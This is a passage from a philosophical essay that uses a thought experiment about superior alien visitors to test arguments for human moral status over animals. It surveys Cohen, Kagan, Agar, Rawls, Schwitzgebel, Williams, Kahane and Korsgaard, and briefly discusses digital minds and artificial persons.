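Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, and the second premise is clearly true, so the first must be rejected. Philosophers have often called this the "argument from marginal cases". Animal Ethics objects to the name because infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities are fully human, and there are many of them.

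Choosing a less demanding capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, does not solve the problem, because pigs have it as well as newborns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that many supposedly human capacities are not clearly unique to humans. Orangutan mothers, for instance, stay with their young for eight to ten years.

If a newborn scores 2, a threshold of 40 leaves it unprotected, and a principle that requires a tenfold gap lets any ordinary adult use it. Both principles therefore fail to protect some humans from other humans, even without any visitors. Enhancement could make this unprotected group much larger. If enhanced humans set the threshold at 400, everyone alive today would fall below it. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan thinks that the possibility of genetic enhancement makes some of these consistency problems worse, though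 he also thinks it may help us understand why people are inviolable.

The argument also applies to some replies that don't appeal to capacities. Oscar Horta's *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap* (2014) extends it to special relationships. If animals count for less because people have no bonds of affection with them, then an orphan whom nobody loves should count for less too.

### Moral agency

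Moral agency, the ability to judge what is right and act on that judgement, is a better candidate than intelligence. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, a 2011 defence of animal research, uses it to answer the symmetry argument. The Gorgons are aliens to whom our finest cities look like ant mounds, and they are considering harmful experiments on humans. If they are amoral, the post argues, asking what they would think about the ethics of this is as meaningless as asking what a lion thinks about the ethics of hunting a gazelle. If they are moral, they will recognise humans as fellow moral agents and accept that "All moral agents in our universe are created equal", so they will leave humans alone, however stupid we seem to them.

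This is optimistic as a prediction, since human slaveholders had moral principles and still enslaved people who had them too. But it has some force as an answer to the symmetry argument. If moral agency is what protects a being from harmful experiments, humans have that protection against Gorgons but mice don't have it against humans, so the second premise of the symmetry argument would be false. Even amoral Gorgons, who would be unable to look for a justification, would have none for experimenting on humans.

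The philosopher Robert C. Jones replied in the comments that moral agency may come in degrees. Children acquire it gradually, and he thought there was evidence of a "proto-ethics" in chimpanzees. The Gorgons might be super moral agents, compared with whom humans are only proto-moral. Jones argued that if this were so, and the defence of animal research were right, humans would have no moral argument against the Gorgons' experiments and ought not to object to them.

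The post's author answered that a quantity can come in degrees and still have a limit, as temperature cannot fall below absolute zero. Someone who understands what moral agency is and fully controls their actions could not do better. This shows that moral agency could have an upper limit, but not that humans have reached it, since few people fully control their actions. A better reply is that moral superiority does not seem to give anyone a right to use others. A saint has no right to experiment on a shoplifter, even though the saint is much better at acting morally.

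That still leaves the humans who are not moral agents. The post's author denied that only an individual's own properties matter. If that were true, he argued, we would owe the remains of someone's child no more respect than a rock. One commenter agreed that the remains deserve respect, but said that this was for the sake of the bereaved, and that the feelings of animals that mourn deserve the same consideration. Concern for the bereaved explains why we should be careful with a body, but it would be a weak protection for a living infant because it would depend on somebody else's love. The Gorgons would not share that love, and they might give human grief as little weight as dairy farmers give to a cow's distress when they take away her calf.

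In *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research*, the philosopher Carl Cohen (1986) gives a fuller version of the argument from moral agency. He holds that rights are claims within a community of moral agents, so anyone who has them must be able to understand rules of duty. He argues that animals cannot, and so have no rights, although people must still treat them humanely. Cohen calls rights "necessarily human", but by his reasoning, non-human visitors who understood duty would also have rights, and humans would have rights against them.

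Cohen replied to the overlap argument that what matters is the kind of being one is, not whether each individual has the capacity for moral judgement. Humans are a kind that can make moral choices, and a disabled human still belongs to that kind. A New York appeals court reasoned similarly in 2014, when it refused to grant a chimpanzee the right to freedom from unlawful detention. Bauer and Svolba write in *Justice at the Margins* that the court relied on chimpanzees' inability to bear legal duties. It acknowledged that some humans are less able to bear them, but said that humans have the ability "collectively".

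In *Carl Cohen's 'Kind' Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, Nathan Nobis (2004) asks what makes somebody "of a kind" that can do what they personally cannot. It isn't enough that the ability is normal for humans, since it is also normal for humans to be over four feet tall, and that doesn't make infants tall. Potential doesn't explain it either, since some people are so badly injured that they could never become moral agents. Cohen's principle seems to imply that a student who has failed every test can pass the course because her classmates are passing.

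Each individual also belongs to many kinds. A pig is a sentient being, and some sentient beings are moral agents, so Nobis concludes that Cohen's strategy would give animals rights too. To avoid this, Cohen would have to show that species is the relevant kind, which his critics dispute.

The visitors could use Cohen's reply too. If they set their threshold at 400 and one of them was born with brain damage and scored 50, they might protect it as a member of their kind while farming humans with the same abilities. Nozick noticed this anomaly in hierarchical views. Two organisms might be identical now, and even in their past and future capacities, but have different statuses because one is a subnormal member of a higher species. Humans would find the visitors' policy outrageous, but they follow roughly the same one when they farm pigs and protect infants who will never be more capable than a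 pig.

### Agreeing to rules

Humans can also agree to limit what they do to one another. People can promise not to kill their neighbours, but they cannot make such a pact with wolves. They might hope to make one with the visitors.

Nozick thought that a being's ability to agree to mutual limits shows that it can observe limits, but not which limits others should observe towards it, or why they should observe any. Two companies may both be able to sign a contract, but neither owes the other a delivery until they have signed one. Humans and the visitors have made no agreement. If the purpose of an agreement is mutual advantage, the visitors have little reason to make one, since they can already take whatever humans might offer.

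Infants cannot make agreements, so the overlap problem returns. Bauer and Svolba, who reject Cohen's reply, try to solve it by changing how the agreement works. They borrow Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, and argue that these people would protect everyone in whom they could recognise themselves. You might imagine living another person's life, or see someone with a severe disability and think that you could have been in that position. Bauer and Svolba argue that nobody can recognise themselves in a cat this way, so all humans are included and animals have less than full moral status.

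This may explain why infants have rights among humans, but visitors choosing principles for themselves might find it as hard to imagine being human as we find it to imagine being a cat. Justice would then not extend to us, even though we could understand the rules and would gladly agree to them.

Nozick suggested that rationality, free will and moral agency matter partly because they help a being guide its life by an overall conception of how it wants to live. He thought that if we forgot each day's events overnight, we would be very different, and others could legitimately treat us very differently. He conjectured that the ability to guide one's life in this way is important because only a being that can shape its life can strive for a meaningful one.

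This could be the important thing that appears between 5 and 50, though infants cannot plan their lives either. Nozick then asked why anyone should not destroy meaningful lives, and left the question open. He also considered whether treating others in certain ways might mean conceding that one's own life is meaningless. He thought this might support side constraints between humans, but it would show only that we have "at least" status 2, which would not protect us from the visitors.

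### Being able to object

Cohen particularly emphasizes consent. He says researchers may experiment on humans only with their voluntary consent, whereas animals cannot in principle give or withhold it. But we usually treat an inability to consent as a reason for more caution. To include a toddler in a drug trial, a doctor needs permission from the child's parents, and there are limits to what they may agree to. If a pig's inability to consent matters at all, it seems to count against the experiment.

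A pig that squeals and pulls away from a needle is objecting in much the way a toddler does, though neither can argue with us as humans could argue with the visitors. The visitors might also raise the standard, as humans have done with pigs, and count objections only from those who have completed the visitors' fourteen further stages.

### What the comparison leaves out

Southan objects that the alien invasion story is "something of a cheat" because it puts humans in the animals' place but leaves them with human minds. Cows and chickens on a farm do not feel the horror and existential anguish that humans would feel there, so our reaction to the human farm may exaggerate what is wrong with an ordinary farm.

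This is a good reason to think that farming humans would be worse, but it doesn't show that farming pigs is permissible, and Southan accepts that animals suffer and want to live. Most people would also still object if the visitors avoided causing anguish by raising people in comfort, never telling them what the farm is for, and killing them painlessly in their sleep. And if a greater capacity for anguish gave a being priority, visitors capable of more anguish than humans can imagine could claim priority over us.

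Southan's other objection, which underlies his story of vegan invaders, is that giving up animal products would not stop humans from killing animals in enormous numbers. Farm machinery crushes small mammals, pesticides poison insects and the wildlife around them, irrigation kills fish, and cities and roads destroy habitats. Southan concludes that humans cannot consistently apply the Golden Rule to other species. In his view, they would have to give up mass agriculture and civilisation to correct the imbalance of power, and any sacrifice short of extinction would be a token one.

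This counts against using the symmetry argument to condemn every harm that humans do to animals. People have to eat, and a farmer who kills mice while harvesting wheat has a better excuse than one who kills pigs when there is plenty of wheat. Visitors who needed land to survive could offer humans the same excuse. But Southan is too quick to call everything else a token. Ending the slaughter of tens of billions of farm animals a year would matter a great deal to those animals, even if tractors went on killing mice. Similarly, visitors who could not avoid building on human land could still stop eating people.

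## Whether greater capacities give higher moral status

The visitors could claim to matter more than humans because they can think, feel or achieve more. People who claim to matter more than pigs on these grounds usually have in mind some form of hierarchy, the view that moral status comes in degrees and rises with a being's capacities. Shelly Kagan defended a detailed version in his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, more or less*.

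### Kagan's limited hierarchy

Kagan calls his opponents unitarians. They think that everyone who counts morally counts equally. Unitarians can still favor rescuing a person over a mouse, because the person usually has more to lose by dying. But, like Singer, they give equal weight to equal pains.

Kagan thinks this creates a problem about fairness. Many people believe we should give some priority to whoever is worse off. Imagine a person whose welfare is 50 and a mouse whose welfare is 5, which is excellent for a mouse. If their claims are equally strong, we should help the mouse first. Kagan finds this implausible and concludes that the mouse's claim is weaker. More generally, he thinks a benefit matters less when it goes to a being of lower status. One simple formula multiplies welfare by status, so if a pig had a fifth of a person's status, 10 units of welfare for the pig would count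 as much as 2 for a person.

Unitarians could stop giving priority to the worse off, or they could accept the result about mice and say that it seems absurd only because humans have never taken mice seriously. If humans side with Kagan, the visitors could use his argument against them. A visitor with a welfare of 500 would presumably find it just as implausible that a contented human, at 50, should be helped first.

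For Kagan, a being's status depends mainly on its own capacities for welfare and for agency, the ability to set and pursue goals. He adds some status for what a being could become or could have become, which raises the status of humans whom brain damage has kept from developing these capacities. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* quotes his view that any autonomy brings some rights and that more autonomy brings stronger ones. He rejects the idea that rights appear suddenly at some level of autonomy.

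This seems to imply that a reflective human has stronger rights than an impulsive one. Kagan avoids the implication by appealing to "practical realism", the view that moral rules must suit the limited agents who live by them. People could not keep track of a different status for every individual, so a workable morality might have a limited hierarchy of five or six levels, with all ordinary adult humans on the same one.

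But practical realism limits only the number of levels, so there could still be levels above ours. Kagan accepts that superior beings would count for more than we do, though he says they would still have strong duties to us. If there are only a few levels because human minds can't handle finer distinctions, visitors who could assess everyone accurately would have less reason to put all humans on one level.

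Kagan doesn't think hierarchy excuses how people now treat animals, which he considers an atrocity. The visitors could likewise have a higher status than humans and still treat humans atrociously.

### A fourth status

Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012), argues that a moral status above ours probably exists, although no human could properly describe it. He starts from three statuses that many philosophers recognise. Rocks have a status of zero, sentient animals such as sheep have more, and persons have more still. All three fall within the range of mental powers we know about. The range above us is vast, since there seems to be no limit to how good reasoning could get, and Agar thinks it probably contains at least one more status. He compares his argument with that of astronomers who expect to find intelligent life elsewhere, but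 they generalise from one planet, whereas he generalises from three statuses.

Three is still very few, and a series can end. In many countries, teenagers can't legally drive at first, then may drive under supervision, and finally get a full licence, but nobody infers that there must be a further licence for outstanding drivers. To know whether a series continues, we need to know what produces each step. Sheep matter in a way that rocks don't because life can go well or badly from a sheep's point of view. On the view Agar mainly discusses, persons differ from sheep because they can answer for their actions and ask others to do the same. Being much better at this doesn't seem to be another step of the same kind.

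Allen Buchanan, whose 2009 paper Agar was answering, holds roughly this position. Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Everyone who can hold one another accountable has the same status, however well they do it, and improving this ability would produce only an enhanced person. He warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence", but he finds the idea of higher statuses unconvincing until somebody can explain what they would be like.

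Agar replies with a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes a being's status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements don't change it, but a large enough one might. Language schools use weak thresholds. Students in an intermediate Spanish class vary a good deal in ability, but one who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. The equality of all existing persons fits a weak threshold as well as a strong one, because nobody has ever had abilities far outside the human range. So human equality, even if we are certain of it, is not evidence that no higher status exists. Douglas also argues that Buchanan has failed to rule out higher statuses.

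Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, reports a related complaint by Stan Husi. With a strong threshold, a being can lose its status by losing a little of the relevant capacity, but gaining any amount of it doesn't raise that status. Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to accept without compelling reasons. Some things do work this way, such as a ladder, which must be long enough to get you onto the roof but gets you no further if it is longer. Buchanan's defenders need to show that personhood works this way too.

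Agar also explains why nobody can describe a higher status. If the qualification for it is a way of reasoning, anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it, if only haltingly, and would therefore qualify. Similarly, someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the key steps of the proof. This explains why we would be ignorant of a higher status if there were one, though Agar accepts that we would be equally ignorant if there were none.

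He therefore suggests that we defer to sincere beings who reason far better than we do, and he thinks they would probably conclude that their status is higher than ours. He compares this to believing that 0.999... equals 1, which still seems absurd to him but which he accepts because he trusts people who are better at mathematics.

David Wasserman doubts that such beings would reach this verdict and that we would have good reason to accept it. He considers Agar's faith in moral expertise extreme even for someone who believes in moral truths. Agar appeals to Michael Smith, who holds that true moral claims are those that everyone would accept if they were ideally rational and informed. But Wasserman points out that Smith's only evidence is the gradual agreement people have reached on issues such as slavery, women's rights and democracy. That agreement moved towards treating more people as equals,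 so it is odd evidence for a future consensus on a new, higher moral status. Mathematicians also have nothing to gain from 0.999... being equal to 1, whereas the visitors, however sincere, would be judging their own case.

### Rawls's range property

John Rawls provides the best defence of a strong threshold. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he bases equality on a "range property", which a being either has or lacks, depending on whether some of its other features fall within a certain range. For example, some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside it. Similarly, people differ in how well they can understand and act on principles of justice, but everyone who can do so well enough is equally a "moral person" and equally entitled to justice. The visitors might be better at this than we are, but they would not be entitled to more justice.

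This shows that equality above a threshold is coherent, but not why being inside the circle matters more than the distance from its centre. Andersson's *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* (2022) collects the main objections. D. A. Lloyd Thomas found it extraordinary that Rawls let his conception of justice settle which property makes people equal, when their equality was supposed to be part of that conception's foundations. Richard Arneson objected that Rawls gives no plausible reason for ignoring differences above the threshold. Thomas Christiano argued that if a capacity gives people their status because it is so valuable, then more of the capacity should be more valuable still. The visitors could use Christiano's argument unchanged to claim a higher status.

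Andersson defends Rawls's threshold by arguing that it applies only to distributive justice, which Rawls understood as fair terms of cooperation between people who take part in a common enterprise. The relevant capacity is then whatever someone needs to take part, and having more than enough doesn't make anyone more of a participant. Andersson adds that people's differing abilities depend on luck, which shouldn't affect their moral status.

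Cooperation does give a reason for a threshold, because taking part requires a minimum level of ability. But it protects humans only if they can join an enterprise with the visitors. As Gray reports, Buchanan compared enhanced people to bridge players and ordinary people to players of Go Fish, a simple children's card game. The bridge players may leave out the Go Fish players because the Go Fish players can't contribute to the game. If the visitors' economy is as demanding as bridge, humans may fall below the minimum for taking part. The argument from luck proves too much for anyone who wants to keep pigs below the threshold, because being born a pig is a matter of luck, just as being cleverer than another person is.

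In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) offers another reason for ignoring the differences, which he calls "opacity respect". To respect people as agents, we treat them as opaque, which means we don't grade the abilities that make them agents. Those abilities still vary, but we have moral reasons to attend only to the range property. This fits much of ordinary life. For example, an election official who gave extra ballots to good reasoners would insult everyone else. However, we don't treat toddlers as opaque, because we need to know what they can manage. The visitors might ask why they should treat us as fellow adults and not as toddlers.

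*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that because any exact line is arbitrary, beings just above and just below it should have similar moral status, and only beings far apart should differ greatly. The paper concludes that we cannot consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that they rank far above other animals. If status levels off above the line, persons are equal, but the cleverest animals have nearly the same status. If it keeps rising, persons can rank far above animals, but more capable persons also rank above less capable ones.

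People who want humans to rank far above animals, but not below the visitors, face the same choice. If moral status rises with capacities steeply enough to put us far above pigs, it could also put the visitors far above us, provided it keeps rising beyond the human level.

### Three routes to superhuman standing

In his 2026 essay, Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might count for more than a human. The most direct is to have much more of whatever gives humans their standing, which could be pleasure and pain, rationality, or the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play. If all beings above some threshold had equal status, such a being would be only our equal. Schwitzgebel suggests that the gap might still be so large that it amounts to a difference in kind, as Agar supposes, or that the being might formally be our equal but have so much at stake that its interests deserve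 greater weight in practice.

Nozick's "utility monster" is an extreme case of having more at stake. The monster gains far more happiness from any sacrifice than the victims lose, so utilitarians seem to have to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. In a 2021 paper on digital minds, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss less fanciful beings called "super-beneficiaries", which are extraordinarily efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could fit nearly three years of enjoyment into a day. If it could also run on a few pence worth of electricity, money spent on it would produce far more welfare than the same amount spent on a human.

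Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries, who would gain more welfare than humans from the same resources, from "super-patients", whose interests would count for more even when they had no more to gain. A super-beneficiary's claim to resources does not depend on higher status, so rejecting Kagan's hierarchy would not by itself protect humans. A unitarian who simply adds up welfare would still give the resources to a digital super-beneficiary. A unitarian who gives priority to the worse off would be more generous to humans, for the same reason she is generous to mice.

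Schwitzgebel next considers whether a being might have higher moral standing than humans because of a capacity we cannot conceive of, just as a sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency. Turtles can feel pleasure and pain, but humans can also consider and follow ethical norms, which may be why humans have higher standing. Some other being might have both of these capacities and a further one, which he calls Z. People who think that moral standing depends on a single property, such as pleasure, can dismiss this possibility, but those who think that several properties contribute have no clear reason to suppose that humans have all of them.

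Schwitzgebel admits that he can present this only in the abstract, and the visitors would have trouble using it. Humans couldn't tell visitors who had Z from visitors who mistakenly believed they had it. And whatever Z added to the visitors' standing, humans would keep the properties that give them theirs, such as the capacity to feel pain.

The remaining route to higher moral status depends on minds that can't be counted one by one, rather than on greater capacities. One such mind is a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge some or all of them. Schwitzgebel thinks the right count might vary with the purpose, and that counting the monster as more than one person for some purposes would give it a kind of partly superhuman standing. If a lifeboat could take either the monster's hundred copies or two humans, it would matter whether each copy had a life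 of its own to lose or only an afternoon's memories. Giving the monster a hundred votes would be harder to justify, because it could split just before every election.

### Standing without feeling

*Artificial Persons* (July 2026) argues that higher faculties can give a being full moral standing even if it feels nothing. The paper starts from Rawls's two moral powers and argues that neither requires sentience, so an AI with both would be a person with the same moral status as humans, able to make valid claims on its own behalf. In the paper's view, current systems don't have these powers and future ones won't develop them spontaneously, but people may soon be able to build systems that have them.

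It looks beyond sentience on the grounds that persons deserve more than having others minimise their pain. It holds that human dignity comes from the ability to act morally and pursue a vision of the good, not from "the qualities we share with shrimp". It also remarks that everyone agrees pigs are sentient, but that this agreement has done little to help them. That is true, but how people treat pigs is not evidence of what they owe them.

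This account would help the visitors less than they might hope, because it requires only a minimum degree of the moral powers and nothing like superintelligence. Unfeeling but reasonable visitors would therefore be our equals, not our superiors. They might reply that if we have dignity because of faculties shrimp lack, they should have more because of faculties we lack. The paper can resist this only if Rawls's minimum is a strong threshold, so it faces the same objections as the range property. It also denies that equal persons must be treated identically. Artificial persons would differ from humans in what they need to survive and why they cooperate, so equal status would leave much unsettled about how they and humans should treat each other.

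### What a higher status would permit

If one of these arguments succeeded, the visitors might conclude that rescuers should save them first, that they may sacrifice humans for their own benefit, and that they may govern humans, but each conclusion needs its own argument.

Priority in rescue is the easiest claim to support. A firefighter who can reach only one of two rooms may reasonably save a person rather than a dog, or a child rather than a ninety-year-old, since the child has more life ahead. If the visitors had much longer and richer lives than ours, a doctor with a single dose of medicine might have to give it to a visitor rather than a human.

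More capable beings may also need less help. Gray argues that radically enhanced people could learn to control their mental states and dampen their pain, which would make them less vulnerable than ordinary humans. He concludes that their moral status would be lower. His conclusion seems to confuse how much someone matters with how much help they need. A strong swimmer matters as much as a weak one, although a lifeguard should swim to the weak one first. But Gray's example shows that beings with higher moral status might get no priority in practice.

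In the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011), Ron Sandler distinguishes a being's moral status from how it should be treated. Dogs and dolphins both deserve compassion, for example, but it isn't compassionate to take a dolphin for a walk. He holds that our status depends on our own capacities and relationships, so the arrival of superior beings would not lower it. A commenter objected that humans would still lose out when goods were scarce. Sandler agreed, but compared this to population growth, which shrinks each person's fair share without lowering anyone's status.

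Terrill (2022), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that if full moral status is the highest there is, and post-persons by definition rank above us, then they have full status and ours becomes partial. But this follows only if "full" means "higher than anyone else's". If it means the protection that comes with being able to reason and answer for oneself, humans keep full status because they can still do both.

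Sacrificing humans is much harder to justify than rescuing others first. The firefighter may leave the ninety-year-old behind to save the child, but he may not throw her into the flames to clear the stairs. To justify sacrificing humans, the visitors must show that no side constraint protects humans from them.

Jeff McMahan suggests a limited difference in moral status between higher beings and us. According to Agar, McMahan thinks that inviolability comes in degrees, because it can be right to sacrifice a few people to save a very large number. Agar's example is sacrificing some workers at a nuclear plant to stop its reactor from destroying a town. Higher beings might be more inviolable than we are, so that sacrificing one of them would have to save more lives than sacrificing a human would. This difference would matter in terrible emergencies, but it would not allow the visitors to farm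 us.

Agar thinks the danger is greater because of "supreme opportunities", his term for chances to gain a large benefit by sacrificing someone. We do not allow researchers to kill one person to find treatments for others. This protection would survive the arrival of post-persons if persons have it because they can reason, but not if they have it because no one involved has a higher status. Agar favours the second explanation because other gaps in status seem to permit sacrifice. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we perform painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for humans. He expects that post-persons could justifiably experiment on us, and concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating them.

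Agar's evidence is weak. A carrot has no interests to sacrifice, and critics of human dominance dispute whether people may perform such experiments on monkeys. His inference is a problem only for people who accept the experiments, since anyone who condemns them can reject it.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds another gap in Agar's argument. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only in morally justified ways, but he predicts our fate from that of monkeys, whom people often mistreat. A fairer comparison would be a world in which people had always treated animals as they should. Animals in that world might be no worse off than if we didn't exist, especially if we had to compensate them for any harm. Douglas adds that even uncompensated harms might not make it wrong to create post-persons, since their lives could be extremely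 rich. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world with only other animals. Persons would make the animals' lives worse, but Douglas doubts that adding them would clearly be wrong.

In a separate paper answering Buchanan, Douglas grants that ordinary humans might lose some immunity to permissible harm if beings of higher status existed, but he replies that the overall distribution of immunity might be no worse. Humans now have a great deal of it and other animals have very little, so a change that took some from humans and gave more to others would not obviously be unfair. People who already accept one unequal distribution can't object to another merely because they are no longer at the top. Terrill suggests strengthening the protections of beings with lower status, so that humans need not fear belonging to that group. This would also immediately benefit animals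 that already have lower status, such as pigs.

Utilitarians reject side constraints, so they cannot distinguish as sharply between rescue and sacrifice. On their view, a large enough benefit to the visitors could justify both, which makes the utility monster much more dangerous to humans than it is on Nozick's view.

How much a being matters is also separate from whether it has authority over others. The joys and miseries of a utility monster with the mind of an infant might count for more than those of a whole city, but nobody should let it run the city. Conversely, as Gray describes it, Buchanan's worry about paternalism is that enhanced people might restrict ordinary people for their own protection even though the two groups had the same moral status. If the visitors have a right to rule, it would have to come from something like better judgement, not from how much they matter.

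## Whether intrinsic or cosmic value favours the superior

Even if the visitors stopped claiming that their interests count for more than ours, they could still argue that the world is better for having beings like them in it, or in charge of it. On this view, a universe full of visitors would be better than a universe full of humans, much as a good novel is better than a bad one, and humans who resisted would be delaying an improvement.

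This claim could mean several things, depending on the kind of value involved. A letter from your late grandmother has value for you, and perhaps for nobody else. Intrinsic value is the value something has in itself, regardless of who benefits. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one extremely beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Something has absolute importance if it matters independently of any particular point of view, or from the point of view of the universe. A sparrow's enjoyment of a dust bath may be intrinsically good without being important in this sense.

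The visitors' gains from ruling are only value for the visitors. To show that the world is better, and not just better for them, with them in charge, they must appeal to intrinsic value or absolute importance.

### A rank that God grants

For most of European history, people who believed in the absolute importance of humans thought it came from God. In Genesis, the grant of dominion that Kundera doubted goes with God's decision to make humans in his own image. *The Human Prejudice* describes how Renaissance Christians celebrated humans as the most perfect beings in creation, and took up the old argument that God had shown human superiority by choosing to become a human being. Martin Luther, by contrast, thought humans were hideously fallen and could do nothing about it by their own efforts. But Williams points out that their fall was a central concern to God, so even wretched humans were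 absolutely important.

If God ranked humans above other animals because humans can reason, then visitors who reason much better have a stronger claim to the top rank. If he simply chose humans, they keep their rank however clever the visitors are, unless he has chosen the visitors too. The visitors might have a scripture that says he has. Humans who doubted it would be in the position of Kundera's horse, which had no part in writing the Genesis account that ranks humans above it.

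Some theologians deny that rank depends on ability. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin*, Mercer supports using AI to enhance humanity and even to produce a posthuman species. Yet he holds that the image of God consists in human dignity and a vocation as co-creators and stewards, and that people's value does not come from their intelligence, productivity or technological power. On this reading, superior visitors would not lower human dignity, but humans also could not cite their intelligence as the reason they rank above pigs.

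A grant of rank also comes with terms. In Genesis, God gives humans dominion over animals and then gives them plants to eat. He permits them to eat animals only eight chapters later, after the flood. Even readers who accept the grant therefore have to distinguish ruling animals from using them. Stewardship is more restrictive, since a steward looks after an estate for its owner, who can dismiss him for ruining it.

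### Williams on the missing test

Williams thought that belief in the absolute importance of humans was dead, or at least dying. The Earth is not at the centre of anything interesting, and other planets may have living creatures of their own. Many people conclude from this that humans are insignificant. Williams thought this conclusion repeated the old mistake, because it still assumes that humans have a definite degree of importance to the cosmos and only changes it from very high to very low.

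Williams's example was Bertrand Russell, who wrote mournfully about the tiny Earth and the pitiless expanses of the universe. The philosopher Frank Ramsey said the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends, perhaps because he weighed 240 pounds. Williams thought Russell had confused failing a test of cosmic significance with recognising that there is no such test. Someone who has never taken a driving test has neither passed nor failed it. If there is no cosmic point of view, our activities can be significant or insignificant only from our own.

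Like us, the visitors can neither pass nor fail the test, because the universe has no opinion. Their mathematics may be far better than ours, and they may find human music dull, but that doesn't change this. Williams did allow that we might meet creatures, as people do in science fiction, whose view of human activities we could respect. That would give us a second opinion, but it would still be the opinion of particular creatures.

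Williams also argued against humans who claim that it is simply better for culture, intelligence and technology to flourish than for other animals to do so. Evolution, he argued, has produced nothing more spectacular than the diversity of insects, yet people kill insects with insecticides. Even if it were better for one sort of animal to flourish, he saw no clear reason why it should be us. People who say they care a great deal about culture are expressing human values, not reporting a fact about the cosmos. He defended loyalty to one's species rather than human superiority, because he thought humans could favour one another without claiming absolute importance.

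### Kahane's reply

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Guy Kahane (2013) argues that Williams dismissed the cosmic point of view too quickly and confused it with objective value, which exists whether or not anyone cares about anything. Williams thought that giving up belief in God meant giving up objective value but left what matters to us untouched. Kahane finds it implausible that the non-existence of God alone rules out objective value. He adds that if being valuable just means being objectively valuable, then without objective value nothing matters, however much we care about it.

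Kahane's more important point is that the cosmic standpoint concerns how much we take into account, not where value comes from. We judge how important the Great Fire was in London in September 1666 by comparing it with whatever else was going on there, and we judge its cosmic importance by comparing it with everything, everywhere. He calls this "a view of *everywhere*" and denies that it is the view of any cosmic observer. People who think that value comes from human attitudes can still ask how much value there is in other galaxies, just as people who think that humans invented mathematics can calculate the age of the universe.

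He also distinguishes value from significance. Pain is as bad in a Lilliputian as in Gulliver, and as bad in a vast universe as in a tiny one. But something is significant only if it has or brings about enough value to deserve attention, and that depends on what else of value is around. A stain on your suit may be worth worrying about on an ordinary morning but not when you have just witnessed a terrible tragedy, even though the stain itself is no less bad.

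This seems right, so the visitors' claim is at least intelligible. They can say that their civilisation contains far more value than ours without imagining a universe that looks on and approves. Williams still has a reply if value comes from the attitudes of particular creatures. Humans and the visitors might then each judge the whole universe by their own values and rank nearly everything in it differently. Unless some values are objective, humans would have no reason to accept the visitors' ranking over their own.

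### If the visitors arrive

Kahane argues that humans might be of immense cosmic significance. Stars and empty space, however vast, have no value of their own that could compete for attention. If there is no other life, nearly everything that matters is on Earth. Nobody yet knows whether there is other life, but the arrival of the visitors would show that there is.

If we give everything on Earth an arbitrary total value of 100, and nothing else in the universe has value, Earth has all the value there is. If the visitors' civilisation has a value of 9,900, Earth's share is only 1 percent. On Kahane's account, human life would then have much less cosmic significance, but no less value. For example, a toothache would hurt as much as before, and a happy childhood would be just as good.

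The loss of significance also has little to do with the visitors' superiority. Earth's share would still be 1 percent if the other 9,900 points were spread over ninety-nine planets of ordinary humans. The visitors' landing would not change that share either. If they had been flourishing in another galaxy for a million years, humans would have had this low cosmic significance all along without knowing it.

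Something of low significance may deserve less attention, but that doesn't make it permissible to harm it. A doctor in a field hospital full of dying soldiers may rightly leave a sprained wrist untreated, but this doesn't entitle her to injure someone's wrist. Similarly, the visitors might reasonably leave humanity out of a short history of the universe. But if they are deciding whether to clear a town for a spaceport, its residents are among those with the most at stake, even if a billion other planets are flourishing.

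Significance would also be a strange thing to pursue for its own sake. The visitors could raise their share of the universe's value from 99 to 100 percent by destroying the Earth, but this would only make the universe 100 points worse. Similarly, humans gain a larger share of whatever matters on Earth each time another species dies out, but nobody thinks this is an argument for extinctions.

### Importance to some creature

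Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Kant, rejects the idea that one kind of creature simply matters more. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that value is "tethered" to creatures for whom things can be good or bad, so nothing can be important without being important to some such creature. A drought matters to a farmer and his cattle, for example, but it would not matter to anyone on a lifeless planet.

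On this view, anyone who says that humans are more important than pigs has to say to whom. Humans may well be more important to humans, but a sow presumably cares more about her piglets than about the farmer's children, and there is no further standpoint from which humans simply matter more. Likewise, the visitors may be enormously important to one another without simply mattering more than humans.

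Korsgaard concludes that a pig's suffering should matter to people as well as to the pig. When people pursue something because it is good for them, they treat it as worth pursuing and expect others to respect it. She argues that in doing so they value themselves as creatures for whom things can be good or bad. Since pigs are such creatures too, people have the same reason to value what is good for pigs.

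One objection to Korsgaard's view is that it makes losses hard to compare. Suppose an ambulance crew can either save one patient's leg or treat another patient's broken toe. Almost everyone thinks losing the leg is worse. But we can ask "worse for whom?", just as Korsgaard asked "important to whom?", and no one faces both injuries. Korsgaard accepts part of this objection. She doubts that we can add up benefits to different creatures, since the total is not good for any of them. Humans could use this doubt to answer visitors who said that their many gains outweighed our losses, but it doesn't tell the ambulance crew which patient to treat.

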